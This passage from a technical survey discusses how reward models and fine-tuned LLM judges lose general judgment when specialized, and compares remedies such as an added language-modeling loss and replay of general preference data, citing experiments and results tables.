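*An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) found signs of such shortcuts in four judges that other teams had fine-tuned. It tested them on LLMBar, a benchmark with four adversarial sets in which the wrong response looks better on the surface, for instance by being more fluent. The fine-tuned judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8% on these sets, below the 50% expected from guessing, while GPT-4 scored between 64.2% and 76.6%.

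Scores that far below chance mean the judges consistently favored surface quality. The researchers didn't test the underlying language models before fine-tuning, so it's unclear whether fine-tuning was the cause. They suspect that learning to write fluent text contributes to the bias. DeBERTa, a much smaller classifier that isn't built to write, did better than the four judges on every adversarial set. General reward models have the weakness too. The older Skywork model scored below chance on the hard pairs of RM-Bench. Specialization probably adds new shortcuts to a model that already has some.

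### Do fine-tuned judges become narrow classifiers?

*JudgeLM* (2023), which introduced one of the four judges, reports that its fine-tuned judge can surpass GPT-4, the model that taught it, on some judging benchmarks. Huang and colleagues ran the four judges on one another's tests to see how far such results extend.

The sharpest drop was in Prometheus, a judge trained to grade one response at a time. On its own test, its grades correlated with the reference grades at 0.86, compared with 0.74 for GPT-4. When it had to choose between two responses on JudgeLM's test, it was right 24.6% of the time, compared with 84.2% for GPT-4. Its accuracy rose to 54.2% when the researchers had it grade each response separately and compared the grades, so a large part of the drop was due to the unfamiliar format.

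Huang and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning a language model as a judge turns it into a task-specific classifier. They trained three models on the same data: a 7-billion-parameter chat model that writes its verdict, the same model with a classification head, and a DeBERTa model one-twentieth the size. On JudgeLM's test, the models scored 82.4%, 82.2% and 81.3%. The larger model's broader abilities evidently added little on this test, but the result doesn't show that fine-tuning removed them.

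The judges' response to new instructions is better evidence that they lost some ability in training. JudgeLM and PandaLM, another of the four judges, didn't explain their reasoning before the verdict when the prompt told them to. Adding worked examples to the prompt cut JudgeLM's accuracy on its own test from 82.4% to 68.6%. But PandaLM may never have had some of the missing ability, because it started from the original LLaMA, a base model without instruction training.

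A later experiment includes the missing comparison with the model before fine-tuning. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wu, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge images, using six datasets that only asked for verdicts on single images. They then tested the models on choosing the better of two images. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each possible answer.

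| Judge | Safety, choosing between two images | Matching a description, choosing between two images |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 73.1 | 59.4 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 49.4 | 55.8 |
| After reinforcement learning | 82.2 | 60.6 |

Supervised fine-tuning raised the score for judging the safety of single images from 72.8 to 89.5, but the score on pairs of images fell by almost 24 points. This is forgetting in the strict sense, since the model could judge pairs before. The six training datasets covered varied subjects but shared a single format, and the variety didn't make up for that.

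The judge trained by reinforcement learning improved on both tests, so a fine-tuned judge doesn't have to become a narrow classifier. It wrote out its reasoning before each verdict and received a reward when the verdict was right, whereas the supervised judge learned to reproduce labels. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of written reasoning.

It is unclear how much of this applies to reward models with a scoring head. Requesting a different kind of verdict in the prompt can't make such a model fail, but the model can still lose features that general judgment depends on.

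### Memorization

A model can also lower its loss by memorizing individual pairs. Each pair has only one label to learn, so a model with billions of weights has ample room to store the labels. In its Command A report, Cohere says that reward models are prone to heavy memorization and that their performance collapses catastrophically on a second pass over the same data, though it gives no figures. Cohere therefore trained in two stages on different data, with a single pass over the first set.

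Cohere also used soft labels, which remove the incentive to widen margins without limit. If the label is a target probability $q$, the loss is lowest at a margin of $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. Cohere gave its most reliable pairs a label of 0.999, which corresponds to a margin of about 6.9, and gave ties a label of 0.5, which corresponds to a margin of 0.

A second epoch isn't always harmful. When Yang and colleagues compared frozen and trained reward models, the loss on held-out pairs settled during the second epoch and didn't improve in a third. Those models used adapters, so training changed far fewer weights. When the researchers trained all the weights, they stopped after one epoch because they considered overfitting more likely.

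Unlike forgetting, memorization also lowers accuracy on new pairs from the specialty. The two are likely to occur together, because a team with few specialized pairs has reason to train on them several times, and each pass can move the weights further from the general model.

### Older judges and newer responses

Singh and colleagues studied weak and strong generators and found failures to generalize, some forgetting and apparent memorization. They treated the weak generators as older models and the strong ones as newer. Their questions came from DeepScaleR, which has 40,000 olympiad-style mathematics problems, and MMLU-Pro, which has 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 fields. Each test pair consisted of a correct and an incorrect response from the same generator. A judge got credit only if it chose correctly in both orders of the pair, so guessing would score about 25%.

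Llama-3.1-8B, Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B served as the backbones, the language models that were fine-tuned as judges. Each went through three training recipes. In supervised fine-tuning, the judge learned to imitate correct written verdicts from GPT-4o. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learned to make right verdicts more likely than wrong ones. The third recipe combined the two.

On DeepScaleR, the nine judges trained on older responses scored 0.9 to 6.2 points lower on newer ones. This is incomplete generalization rather than forgetting, because training on older responses also improved every judge's accuracy on newer ones. Mistral-24B with DPO, for example, went from 38.0% to 65.4%. The newer responses were harder to judge even before training, when the backbones scored 2.7 to 4.7 points lower on them.

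The gains from training on newer responses rather than older ones were smallest with supervised fine-tuning alone, where one judge improved by 0.3 points. The paper's text lists the largest gain as 7.6 points for Mistral-24B with DPO, but its full results show 4.4 for that judge and 7.6 for Ministral-8B with the combined recipe. On older responses, judges trained on newer responses ranged from 3.3 points worse to 2.1 points better than judges trained on older ones. These differences don't measure forgetting, because they compare separately trained models. On MMLU-Pro, where the results cover only Ministral-8B and Mistral-24B, the drops were at most 1.8 points and the gains from retraining at most 4.4.

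Only one of the experiments could reveal forgetting. Singh and colleagues took the DPO judges trained for three epochs on older DeepScaleR responses and trained them for one more epoch on newer responses. They compared these judges with ones trained only on newer responses. On older responses, the judges with continued training did better for Llama-8B and Mistral-24B but worse for Ministral-8B.

The full results also cover the same judges before the extra epoch, which gives a direct measure of forgetting. The table gives accuracy in percent on questions that weren't in the training data. A higher DPO coefficient $\beta$ keeps the judge closer to its starting point during training.

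| Backbone | Responses | Before | After, $\beta = 1.0$ | After, $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | Older | 39.4 | 40.1 | 40.1 |
| Llama-8B | Newer | 33.9 | 37.2 | 38.4 |
| Ministral-8B | Older | 56.4 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Ministral-8B | Newer | 54.9 | 54.8 | 53.1 |
| Mistral-24B | Older | 68.6 | 66.8 | 64.5 |
| Mistral-24B | Newer | 65.4 | 66.1 | 62.4 |

At $\beta = 1.0$, the setting used for the main results, Llama-8B lost nothing on older responses and the other two models lost 1.1 and 1.7 points. With about 2,500 test pairs, losses that small could be due to chance. The 4.1 points that Mistral-24B lost at $\beta = 0.1$ are less likely to be. Only the generators changed between stages, which is a mild shift, so a move from general to medical preferences could do more damage.

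The most likely explanation for the larger loss is memorization; it probably isn't just new learning displacing old. At $\beta = 0.1$, Mistral-24B also lost 3.0 points on newer responses, the kind it was training on, but on questions from its training set, its accuracy on newer responses it hadn't seen rose from 72.2% to 73.8%. Similarly, Ministral-8B gained 4.9 points on familiar questions and lost 1.7 on unfamiliar ones. The older and newer training sets contain the same questions, so the extra epoch was a fourth pass over them. If memorization is the cause, new questions or fewer passes would have helped these judges more than a remedy for forgetting.

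## Adding a language-modeling loss

A reward model inherits its knowledge of language from next-word prediction, but the ranking loss does nothing to maintain that knowledge. One remedy is to keep training the model to predict text while it learns to score. The model then has two output layers on top of the same hidden states. One is the scoring head. The other is the language-model head, which turns each hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Training minimizes a weighted sum of two losses,

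$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \mu\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t}\log p(y_{c,t}\mid x,\, y_{c,<t}),$$

where $y_{c,t}$ is the $t$-th token of the preferred response and $y_{c,<t}$ are the tokens before it. The text loss is low when the model gives each of those tokens a high probability.

Suppose the preferred response has three tokens, with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The text loss is $-\ln(0.5 \times 0.25 \times 0.8) \approx 2.30$. If the pair's margin is 1.0, the ranking loss is 0.31, and with $\mu = 0.1$ the total is 0.54. A real response has hundreds of tokens, so its summed text loss can be hundreds of times the ranking loss, and $\mu$ has to be small to keep the text loss from dominating the total.

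Each head receives gradients only from its own loss, while the layers below receive gradients from both losses. A change to the hidden states that improves the ranking but makes them useless for predicting text therefore raises the total loss. The method needs no extra data because it uses the preferred responses already in the preference pairs. Developers can discard the language-model head after training, so scoring takes no more compute than before.

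A team that specializes someone else's reward model may not have a language-model head to train. *Improving Reward Models with Synthetic Critiques* (2024), for example, builds its reward models by replacing a language model's final layer with a scoring layer. The team would have to take the missing head from the original base model, but the general stage may already have changed the hidden states from those the head was trained on.

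### Preference model pretraining

The combined loss goes back to Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. To reduce the number of human comparisons a reward model needs, they added a stage called preference model pretraining between ordinary language-model training and fine-tuning on human preferences. In this stage, the model learned from millions of comparisons derived from public sources such as Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia's edit history. The pretrained models then needed fewer examples to learn human preferences.

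Askell and colleagues compared several losses for this stage and found that models transferred better to new preference data when they also learned to predict the better text in each pair. They hypothesized that a model trained only on ranking can rely on trivial features, which is the shortcut problem. Predicting every word of a response is much harder to do with a shortcut. But they measured how well pretraining prepared a model for the next stage, not whether the model keeps its general judgment during that stage.

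### A direct test of forgetting

In 2023, Cheng and colleagues tested whether the loss helps a reward model retain its general judgment. They simulated specialist preferences by having ChatGPT answer each of 13,000 instructions as a researcher, a corporate manager, a poet and a talk-show host. The researcher's answer counted as better than the others in the academic domain, the manager's in business, the poet's in literature and the host's in entertainment. Each domain had about 52,000 pairs of answers, with 5% held out for testing. The specialty is therefore largely recognizing a style of writing, which is easier to simulate than expertise.

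The base models were LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model without instruction training, and Alpaca-7B, the same model fine-tuned on 52,000 responses from a GPT-3 model. In the general stage, the researchers trained the reward models on about 91,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. They then trained a separate copy on each domain for one epoch, with a text-loss weight of 0, 0.1 or 1. They tested the copies on held-out helpfulness and harmlessness pairs and on two other general datasets, WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to questions, and GPT-4-LLM contains responses from three models, ranked by GPT-4's quality scores.

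The table gives accuracy in percent for LLaMA, averaged over the four domains from the full results in the appendix.

| | Helpful | Harmless | WebGPT | GPT-4-LLM | Specialty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before specialization | 73.0 | 72.5 | 64.0 | 90.8 | – |
| Ranking loss only | 71.3 | 72.6 | 60.7 | 85.4 | 83.1 |
| Text loss, weight 0.1 | 71.4 | 72.7 | 60.7 | 84.6 | 82.9 |
| Text loss, weight 1 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 61.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |

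Cheng and colleagues conclude that a weight of 0.1 preserves general judgment significantly better while barely reducing accuracy on the specialty. That accuracy did fall only slightly, from 83.07 to 82.90 in their averages. The evidence for better general judgment is weaker. It comes from plots of accuracy during training, and by the end the model with the language-modeling loss was ahead by 0.1 points on helpfulness and behind by 0.8 on GPT-4-LLM. A difference of 0.1 points, from one run of each setting, is no evidence of an effect. A weight of 1 reduced the drop on helpfulness from 1.7 points to 0.9, but lowered accuracy on the specialty by 4 points.

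There was also little forgetting to prevent. Harmlessness didn't fall, and the learning rate was low, at $10^{-6}$. The appendix includes one case of severe damage. For a fifth domain, "Normal", the researchers made the original Alpaca answers the preferred ones, so the reward model learned to rank an older GPT-3 model's answers above ChatGPT's. Its accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell from 90.8% to 33.1%. With the text loss it fell further, to 30.1% at a weight of 0.1 and 23.7% at a weight of 1. Accuracy this far below 50% means that the model could still tell the responses apart but now ranked them in the opposite order. The preference labels trained the model toward something like that reversal, at least for ChatGPT's role-played answers. The text loss didn't limit the reversal, probably because the model was also learning to write the older answers.

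Broader data in the general stage helped more, though mostly on GPT-4-LLM. Cheng and colleagues trained another LLaMA model on the WebGPT and GPT-4-LLM training pairs as well as the original comparisons, then specialized it with the ranking loss alone. Its accuracy on GPT-4-LLM fell only 0.3 points, from 96.8% to 96.5%, while the narrower model lost 5.4 points. Even after training on the "Normal" domain, the broader model scored 78.5% on GPT-4-LLM. Training directly on such pairs may have widened their margins, so their rankings took longer to reverse. Both models lost 3.4 points on WebGPT, though the broader one started 7 points higher, and they lost 1.5 and 1.7 points on helpfulness. Specialty accuracy dropped slightly, to 82.2%.

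Using the text loss in the general stage, at a weight of 0.1, lowered the general model's accuracy before specialization on every test set. Specialization then reduced its helpfulness accuracy by only 0.9 points, but the model still ended no higher than the one trained without the text loss. On GPT-4-LLM it lost 10 points, compared with 5 without the text loss. The researchers suspect that learning to write the helpfulness and harmlessness responses moved the model away from the kind of text in GPT-4-LLM.

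The helpfulness accuracy of Alpaca, the instruction-tuned base, fell by 3.3 points, about twice as much as LLaMA's, and Alpaca reached only 80.4% on the specialties. Its accuracy fell less on GPT-4-LLM, by 2.3 points, possibly because that dataset uses the same instructions as Alpaca's training.

### The Generalizable Reward Model

Yang and colleagues, who compared frozen and trained layers in reward models, developed the text loss into a method they call the Generalizable Reward Model, or GRM. Their aim was to prevent feature distortion. They write the combined loss as

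$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}$ is one of three text losses.

They derive these losses from a contest between the reward model and an adversary, a language model $\pi$ that looks for responses with high scores:

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\theta) + \gamma \max_\pi \big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r_\theta(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big)\Big\}.$$

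The reward model has to rank the training pairs correctly while leaving the adversary little to gain. The adversary's best strategy has a known formula,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r_\theta(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. With this strategy the adversary gains $\beta\log Z(x)$ on prompt $x$. Solving the formula for that quantity gives

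$$\beta\log Z(x) = r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\pi^*(y\mid x) + \beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

for any response $y$. The ranking loss doesn't fix the offset of the scores, so one can set the average score of the preferred responses to zero. Averaging the equation over those responses removes the first term on the right, and the last term doesn't depend on the reward model. What remains is $-\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\log\pi^*(y_c\mid x)]$, the usual next-word loss on the preferred responses. Rewriting part of the ranking loss in terms of $\pi^*$ in the same way produces the DPO loss on the preferred and rejected responses.

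The derivation motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works. The reward scores fully determine $\pi^*$, but computing it would require summing over every possible response, so Yang and colleagues replace it with an ordinary language-model head that shares the reward model's hidden states. The reward scores don't determine this head's output, so a low text loss no longer guarantees that an adversary has little to gain.

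The three variants use the next-word loss, the DPO loss, and a version of the DPO loss that omits the reference model to save memory. With 40,000 training pairs, they scored 78.7, 71.6 and 76.6 respectively on HHH-Alignment, compared with 70.3 for the ranking loss alone. With 400,000 pairs, all three scored between 79 and 80. The researchers made the next-word version the default because it takes the least compute and was the most reliable.

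The next table compares the default with the ranking loss alone, in reward models built on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. The training pairs come from Unified-Feedback. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench, which has human judgments of chatbot responses, are out-of-distribution.

| Training pairs | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 66.1 → 69.0 | 65.1 → 71.9 | 67.7 → 69.8 |
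| 40,000 | 68.8 → 71.5 | 70.3 → 78.7 | 69.1 → 73.0 |
| 400,000 | 72.1 → 73.2 | 73.4 → 79.8 | 71.2 → 73.4 |

The gains are consistent, and the model trained on 40,000 pairs with the text loss beat the one trained on 400,000 pairs without it on both out-of-distribution tests. An average of three separately trained reward models, a more compute-intensive way to improve generalization, scored 72.2 on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs and 76.8 with 400,000. But HHH-Alignment has only 221 pairs, so each score has a standard error of about 3 points. GRM's scoring head also had an extra layer, while the comparison model's was linear, which could explain some of the difference.

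On RewardBench, which is larger, the researchers also tried GRM with a linear head. After training on 400,000 pairs, the 7-billion-weight Mistral model averaged 76.3 without the text loss and 79.5 with it. With 40,000 pairs, the averages were 68.2 and 78.3. More than half of that 10-point gain came from the reasoning category, where the score rose from 57.9 to 82.5. Reasoning scores were unstable in this experiment. Label smoothing, which only discourages overconfident predictions, raised the reasoning score to 79.7, and adding a required margin to the ranking loss lowered it to 43.6. The text loss raised the score on difficult chat pairs by less than 2 points.

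In a larger test, Yang and colleagues trained all the weights of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which scored 87.0 on RewardBench. An existing reward model with the same base model and training data scored 84.7, but it came from another project, so the two may also have differed in training settings.

The method made a larger difference when the scores were used to choose responses. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality, labeled 20,000 pairs with it, and trained reward models of the same size or smaller on those labels. For each of 1,000 prompts, the trained models then picked the response they scored highest from up to 405 candidates. With Mistral as the base, the ordinary reward model's picks had a true score of about 0.5 and GRM's had about 1.5, where 0 is the average without selection.

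They also trained a language model on each reward model's scores with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. The ordinary reward models soon led to over-optimization, whereas with GRM true quality rose along with the scores. GPT-4o then compared the resulting language models on 100 prompts. When the reward models were built on Gemma, it preferred the language model trained with GRM on 68 prompts and the alternative on 27. With Mistral, it preferred them on 73 and 21 prompts, respectively. GRM's advantage may be smaller in normal practice, because the researchers set the penalty for moving away from the reference model to zero, which makes over-optimization much more likely.

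All of these models started from a language model and went through a single stage of preference training. The results show that the text loss helps a reward model generalize from its training pairs, but they don't test forgetting, because no general reward model existed before that stage. The loss had almost no effect on forgetting in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, the only one to measure it, although it was reasonable to hope that a loss which limits distortion would also limit forgetting.

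The two teams' weights may be closer than they look. GRM's default text loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi(y_c\mid x))$ with $\beta = 0.1$. For a long response, $\log\pi$ is a large negative number, so the loss is almost exactly $\beta$ times the plain next-word loss. The default of $\alpha = 0.01$ is therefore equivalent to a weight of about 0.001 on the plain loss. Yang and colleagues also tried the plain loss with 40,000 pairs, and the model scored 80.7 on HHH-Alignment at a weight of 0.001 but only 72.4 at 0.005. Cheng and colleagues' formula sums over tokens, which would make their weight of 0.1 a hundred times stronger than GRM's. If their program averaged over tokens instead, as many do, a weight of 0.1 on a 150-token response would come to about 0.0007 per token, close to GRM's value. A weight copied from a paper will therefore have the same effect only if the loss is summed or averaged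 in the same way.

### Later joint objectives

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) developed *HAF-RM* at about the same time as GRM, and it is the nearest thing to an independent test of GRM. Their method adds a DPO loss to the ranking loss, again on shared hidden states. They trained three language models of 2.7 to 7 billion weights on five preference datasets. Average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same dataset rose by 3.4 to 4.8 points over the ranking loss alone.

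The out-of-distribution results are more mixed. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on related parts of RewardBench, the average gains were 1.7, 6.8 and 7.8 points for the three base models. (Their table lists the 1.7 as 8.35, the sum of the five differences instead of their average.) Three of the 15 combinations of model and dataset gained more than 20 points, and four lost accuracy. The added loss also modestly improved response selection. The reward model built on Phi-2, the smallest base model, chose GPT-4's favorite of four responses 33.8% of the time with the added loss and 27.4% without it, against 25% for random choice.

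More recent work trains the model to predict critiques, which explain why a response is good or bad, instead of preferred responses, which are examples of good writing. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) found that models trained to write critiques also became better at choosing between two responses on RewardBench, without any training on that task. Critiquing and ranking responses therefore seem to draw on some of the same features.

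*MM-RLHF* (2025) trains a reward model for images and text with both a critique loss and a scoring loss. The model first writes a critique, then scores the response with the critique as part of its input. Training on human annotators' brief reasons for their choices brought no significant improvement, and the critique loss became useful only after the researchers expanded those reasons. Because the model has to write before it can score, this approach gives up one advantage of the text loss.

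*Joint Reward Modeling* (Yang, Long et al., 2026) keeps the advantage. Its reward model judges edited images and learns from 200,000 preference pairs with critiques by GPT-5. After training, it scores an image without writing anything. The text loss has a weight of 0.7, far higher than in GRM. To find out which property of the text mattered, the researchers changed only the text and kept the same images and preference labels.

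| Text in the added loss | EditReward-Bench | MMRB2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2 | 65.2 |
| Neutral captions | 82.3 | 67.1 |
| Critiques shuffled among the examples | 68.3 | 59.2 |
| Critiques written without seeing the score | 84.0 | 68.2 |
| Critiques written to fit the score | 85.1 | 69.3 |

Captions that described the edit without judging it produced about half of the gain on both benchmarks, while shuffled critiques seriously hurt performance. The order was the same when the researchers trained an image editor on the scores. Matched critiques gave the best results, captions did slightly better than no text, and shuffled critiques did worst. Because GPT-5 wrote both the captions and the critiques, part of the gain is probably new knowledge from a stronger model rather than retention of what the reward model already knew.

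*mR3* (2025) trains a multilingual judge on reasoning and verdicts with a text loss alone, so no ranking loss can damage its ability to write. *Reward Guided Decoding for Generative Recommendation* (2026) trains a recommendation model and its reward model together but lets the reward loss change only the scoring components. This prevents the reward loss from distorting the generator's features, but also from improving them for judging.

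The combined loss hasn't become standard. For example, *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each preference and group of annotators it studies, using only the ranking loss.

### What does the text loss protect?

The text loss may produce the gains by preserving features that the model acquired in pretraining, by preventing overfitting to the preference pairs, or only by slowing how fast the model learns to rank. The best approach depends on which explanation is right. For example, if slower learning is enough, a team can lower the learning rate and skip the second head.

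Slower learning doesn't fit the GRM results. A model that had learned less from its preference pairs should do worse on new pairs from the same source, but GRM did better on them at every dataset size. In the image-editing experiments, the ranking loss fell faster with the text loss than without it. Slower learning is harder to rule out for Cheng and colleagues' results at a weight of 1, where the model learned less of the specialty and forgot slightly less of everything else. One could settle this by stopping a ranking-only run when it reached the same specialty accuracy, 78.9%, and comparing general accuracy there.

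Overfitting explains more, since the text loss made the biggest difference in small datasets, where overfitting is worst. It also still worked when Yang and colleagues flipped a quarter of the preference labels, which made the other reward models much easier to exploit. However, other measures against overfitting didn't have the same effect. With 40,000 pairs, label smoothing lowered accuracy on HHH-Alignment from 70.3 to 68.8. A penalty that pushes up the scores of preferred responses, which comes from a similar derivation but needs no language-model head, scored 70.0. So the text itself seems to matter, although the penalty left out the $Z(x)$ term and isn't an exact counterpart.

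In the most informative ablation, Yang and colleagues replaced the preferred responses with unrelated text, computing the text loss on a sample of RedPajama, a public collection of web pages, books and scientific papers. With 400,000 pairs, this worked as well as using the preferred responses, scoring 79.2 on HHH-Alignment and 74.3 on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs, it scored 74.5 and 72.9, preserving half of the original gain on the first test and nearly all of it on the second. The RedPajama text contains no information about which response people prefer, so this part of the benefit must come from keeping general language features in use. The rest may come from practice on the kind of text the model has to judge.

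Shuffled critiques do harm and web text doesn't, although both are unrelated to the example. The model can predict web text from the words that come before it. A shuffled critique is paired with an image that doesn't help predict it, so the best the model can do is learn to ignore the image, which a judge of images needs to use.

There is no direct evidence that the text loss preserves existing features. Yang, Long and colleagues measured the effective rank of the hidden states, roughly the number of independent directions they use. The rank was 47 with the ranking loss alone, 79 with captions and 92 with critiques, which fits the idea that ranking alone leads to a few simple features. But they didn't report the rank before reward training, so it isn't clear whether the text loss preserved old directions or created new ones. The text loss is also less strict than anchoring, which penalizes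 changes in the hidden states directly. It lets them change as long as the language-model head can still predict text from them.

Preserving features during training may also explain why the language-modeling loss can help where an instruction-tuned base didn't. Alpaca had gone through text training before it became a reward model, but nothing preserved the resulting features during training with the ranking loss, whereas the added loss acts at every step. Cheng and colleagues also suspect that Alpaca had overfitted to GPT-3's answers, so its text training may have done some harm. Instruction tuning doesn't generally hurt reward models, though. GRM worked well on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma and Mistral, and in experiments by Liu, Shen and colleagues, the instruction-tuned Mistral made a better reward model than the base version, by 6 points with the ranking loss alone.

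For specialization, the content of the text is probably the main weakness. The text loss adds a term with its own gradient, $g_{\text{text}}$, to the earlier formula for conflicting gradients:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} \;-\; \eta\,\mu\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{text}}.$$

The text loss protects general judgment only if the last inner product is positive, meaning that learning to predict the text also helps to rank general pairs. In the GRM experiments, the preferred responses came from one of the largest and most varied preference collections, whereas in a specialized stage they come from the specialty. Training a reward model to write cardiology advice preserves the features it needs for that task, but there is no particular reason it would preserve those needed to judge code or poetry. On GPT-4-LLM, the text loss made forgetting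 slightly worse, as one would expect if the inner product were negative there.

The RedPajama result suggests an inexpensive change, which is to compute the text loss on broad public text instead of the specialty's preferred responses. A hospital could do this even without access to general preference pairs. None of these experiments tested it on a reward model that had already been through a general stage. A proper test would specialize the same general reward model separately with the ranking loss alone, with a text loss on specialty text added, and with a text loss on broad text added, then compare general accuracy at equal specialty accuracy. It should also include a run at a lower learning rate. Broad text can keep a model's knowledge of language in use, but unlike general preference pairs, it doesn't show which responses people preferred.

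## Replaying general preference data

Replay keeps general preference pairs in the training mix during the specialized stage, so the model continues to practise the judgments it should keep. If general pairs make up a share $\lambda$ of the mix, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$ is the average ranking loss on specialized pairs and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}}$ the average on general ones. Some papers attach the symbol to the other term. *Pareto Continual Learning* (2025) puts $\lambda$ on the new data, so a value of 0.9 there means a 10% share of old data.

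If general pairs make up 10% of the training data, a batch of 64 pairs has on average 6.4 general pairs and 57.6 specialized ones. One pass through 3,000 medical pairs then takes about 52 batches and uses about 333 general pairs, which makes training 11% longer. If developers draw the pairs at random, only about one batch in 850 has no general pairs. But if the general data cover ten subjects equally, any given subject is missing from 53% of batches, so replay protects it only on average over many steps.

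The earlier formula for conflicting gradients shows what the added pairs do. With replay, a small step changes the general loss by approximately

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\big[(1-\lambda)\; g_{\text{old}}\cdot g_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\|g_{\text{old}}\|^2\big].$$

The last term always lowers the general loss. Suppose the general gradient is $(1, 0)$ and the specialized gradient is $(-1, 2)$. Their inner product is −1, so at a 10% share the bracket is $-0.9 + 0.1 = -0.8$ and the general loss still rises. It stops rising only at a share of 50%. In practice the general gradient is small at first, because the general stage has just minimized that loss, and it grows as the model forgets. A 10% share therefore allows some forgetting before the two terms balance, which happens when the general gradient is nine times as large as the part of the specialized gradient that opposes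 it.

### What to replay

General preference pairs with their original labels are the best data to replay, because they record the preferences that the reward model should retain. Most research on replay concerns language models, where the replayed data is pretraining text. A reward model can train on such text only through a language-modeling loss.

A team without the original pairs can use the earlier general reward model to label new ones. The team gathers general prompts, samples two responses to each, scores them with a frozen copy of that model, and adds the pairs to the specialized training data. If the frozen model's margin is 1.0, the label should be the corresponding probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred, 0.73, rather than a plain win for that response. Training on this soft label pulls the new model's margin back toward 1.0, whether it has drifted above or below.

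Relabeling works at scale. Cohere relabeled the 4 million lower-quality samples of its first training stage with an ensemble of reward models, although it did so to clean the data rather than for retention. But the labels copy the earlier model's mistakes. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), which updates a language model and its reward model in turn, argues that pairs labeled by the original reward model reflect only its initial abilities, and so give limited guidance in later rounds. That matters less for replay, because the team wants to keep those initial abilities.

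### What theory predicts

For generative models, there is an exact result on how much a given share preserves. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, treat old and new behavior as two probability distributions over outputs, $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$. The model is a blend of the two,

$$q_w = w\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,p_{\text{new}},$$

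and training adjusts only the weight $w$. It minimizes the forward KL divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from that of the data. With unlimited data, this is the same as ordinary next-word training.

If all the data are new, training reduces $w$, the share of the model's probability on the old behavior, to zero, even though the model contains a perfect copy of that behavior. When old and new outputs don't overlap, the loss is $-\ln(1-w)$, which falls from 0.69 at $w = 0.5$ to 0.11 at $w = 0.1$ and 0 at $w = 0$. If a share $\lambda$ of the data is old, the data distribution is $\lambda\,p_{\text{old}} + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{new}}$, which the model matches exactly at $w = \lambda$. This is the only optimum because KL divergence is zero only for identical distributions. A model trained with 10% replay therefore keeps 10% of its probability on the old behavior.

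The proof requires that the model can represent both distributions exactly, that the distributions stay fixed while $w$ changes, and that training reaches the optimum with unlimited data. It holds for distributions of any shape, but the paper's estimates of how fast forgetting happens assume Gaussian distributions.

This rule need not hold for a ranking loss. The probabilities in the theorem add up to 1 across all outputs, so making general responses more likely makes medical ones less likely. A reward model estimates a separate probability for each pair, so it can score a good cardiology answer higher without scoring a good poem lower. If the two datasets never contradict each other and the model is flexible enough, the same scores minimize both terms of the mixed loss, and the optimum is the same at a 1% share as at 50%. The share still matters in practice because both kinds of pairs are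 fit with the same weights and training stops long before any optimum, but retention need not be proportional to it.

Contradictory labels are the exception. Suppose general annotators always prefer response A to response B, specialists always prefer B, and a share $\lambda$ of the training examples of this pair comes from the general annotators. The loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of $\lambda$, as in the theorem, so the model ranks A above B only if $\lambda$ exceeds half. At a 10% share, the margin for A that minimizes the loss is $\ln(0.1/0.9) \approx -2.2$, which ranks B higher.

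### Choosing the share

Developers usually try several shares of general data and keep the best. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) cautions that, in pretraining, a ratio chosen in one setup may not remain the best when the model size, training budget or amount of repeated data changes. Two methods from 2026, both developed for language models, adjust replay during training instead of using a fixed ratio.

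Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, make old and new text compete for places in each batch. Every candidate text $x$ gets the score

$$\rho(x) = \ell_{\text{now}}(x) - \ell_{\text{ref}}(x),$$

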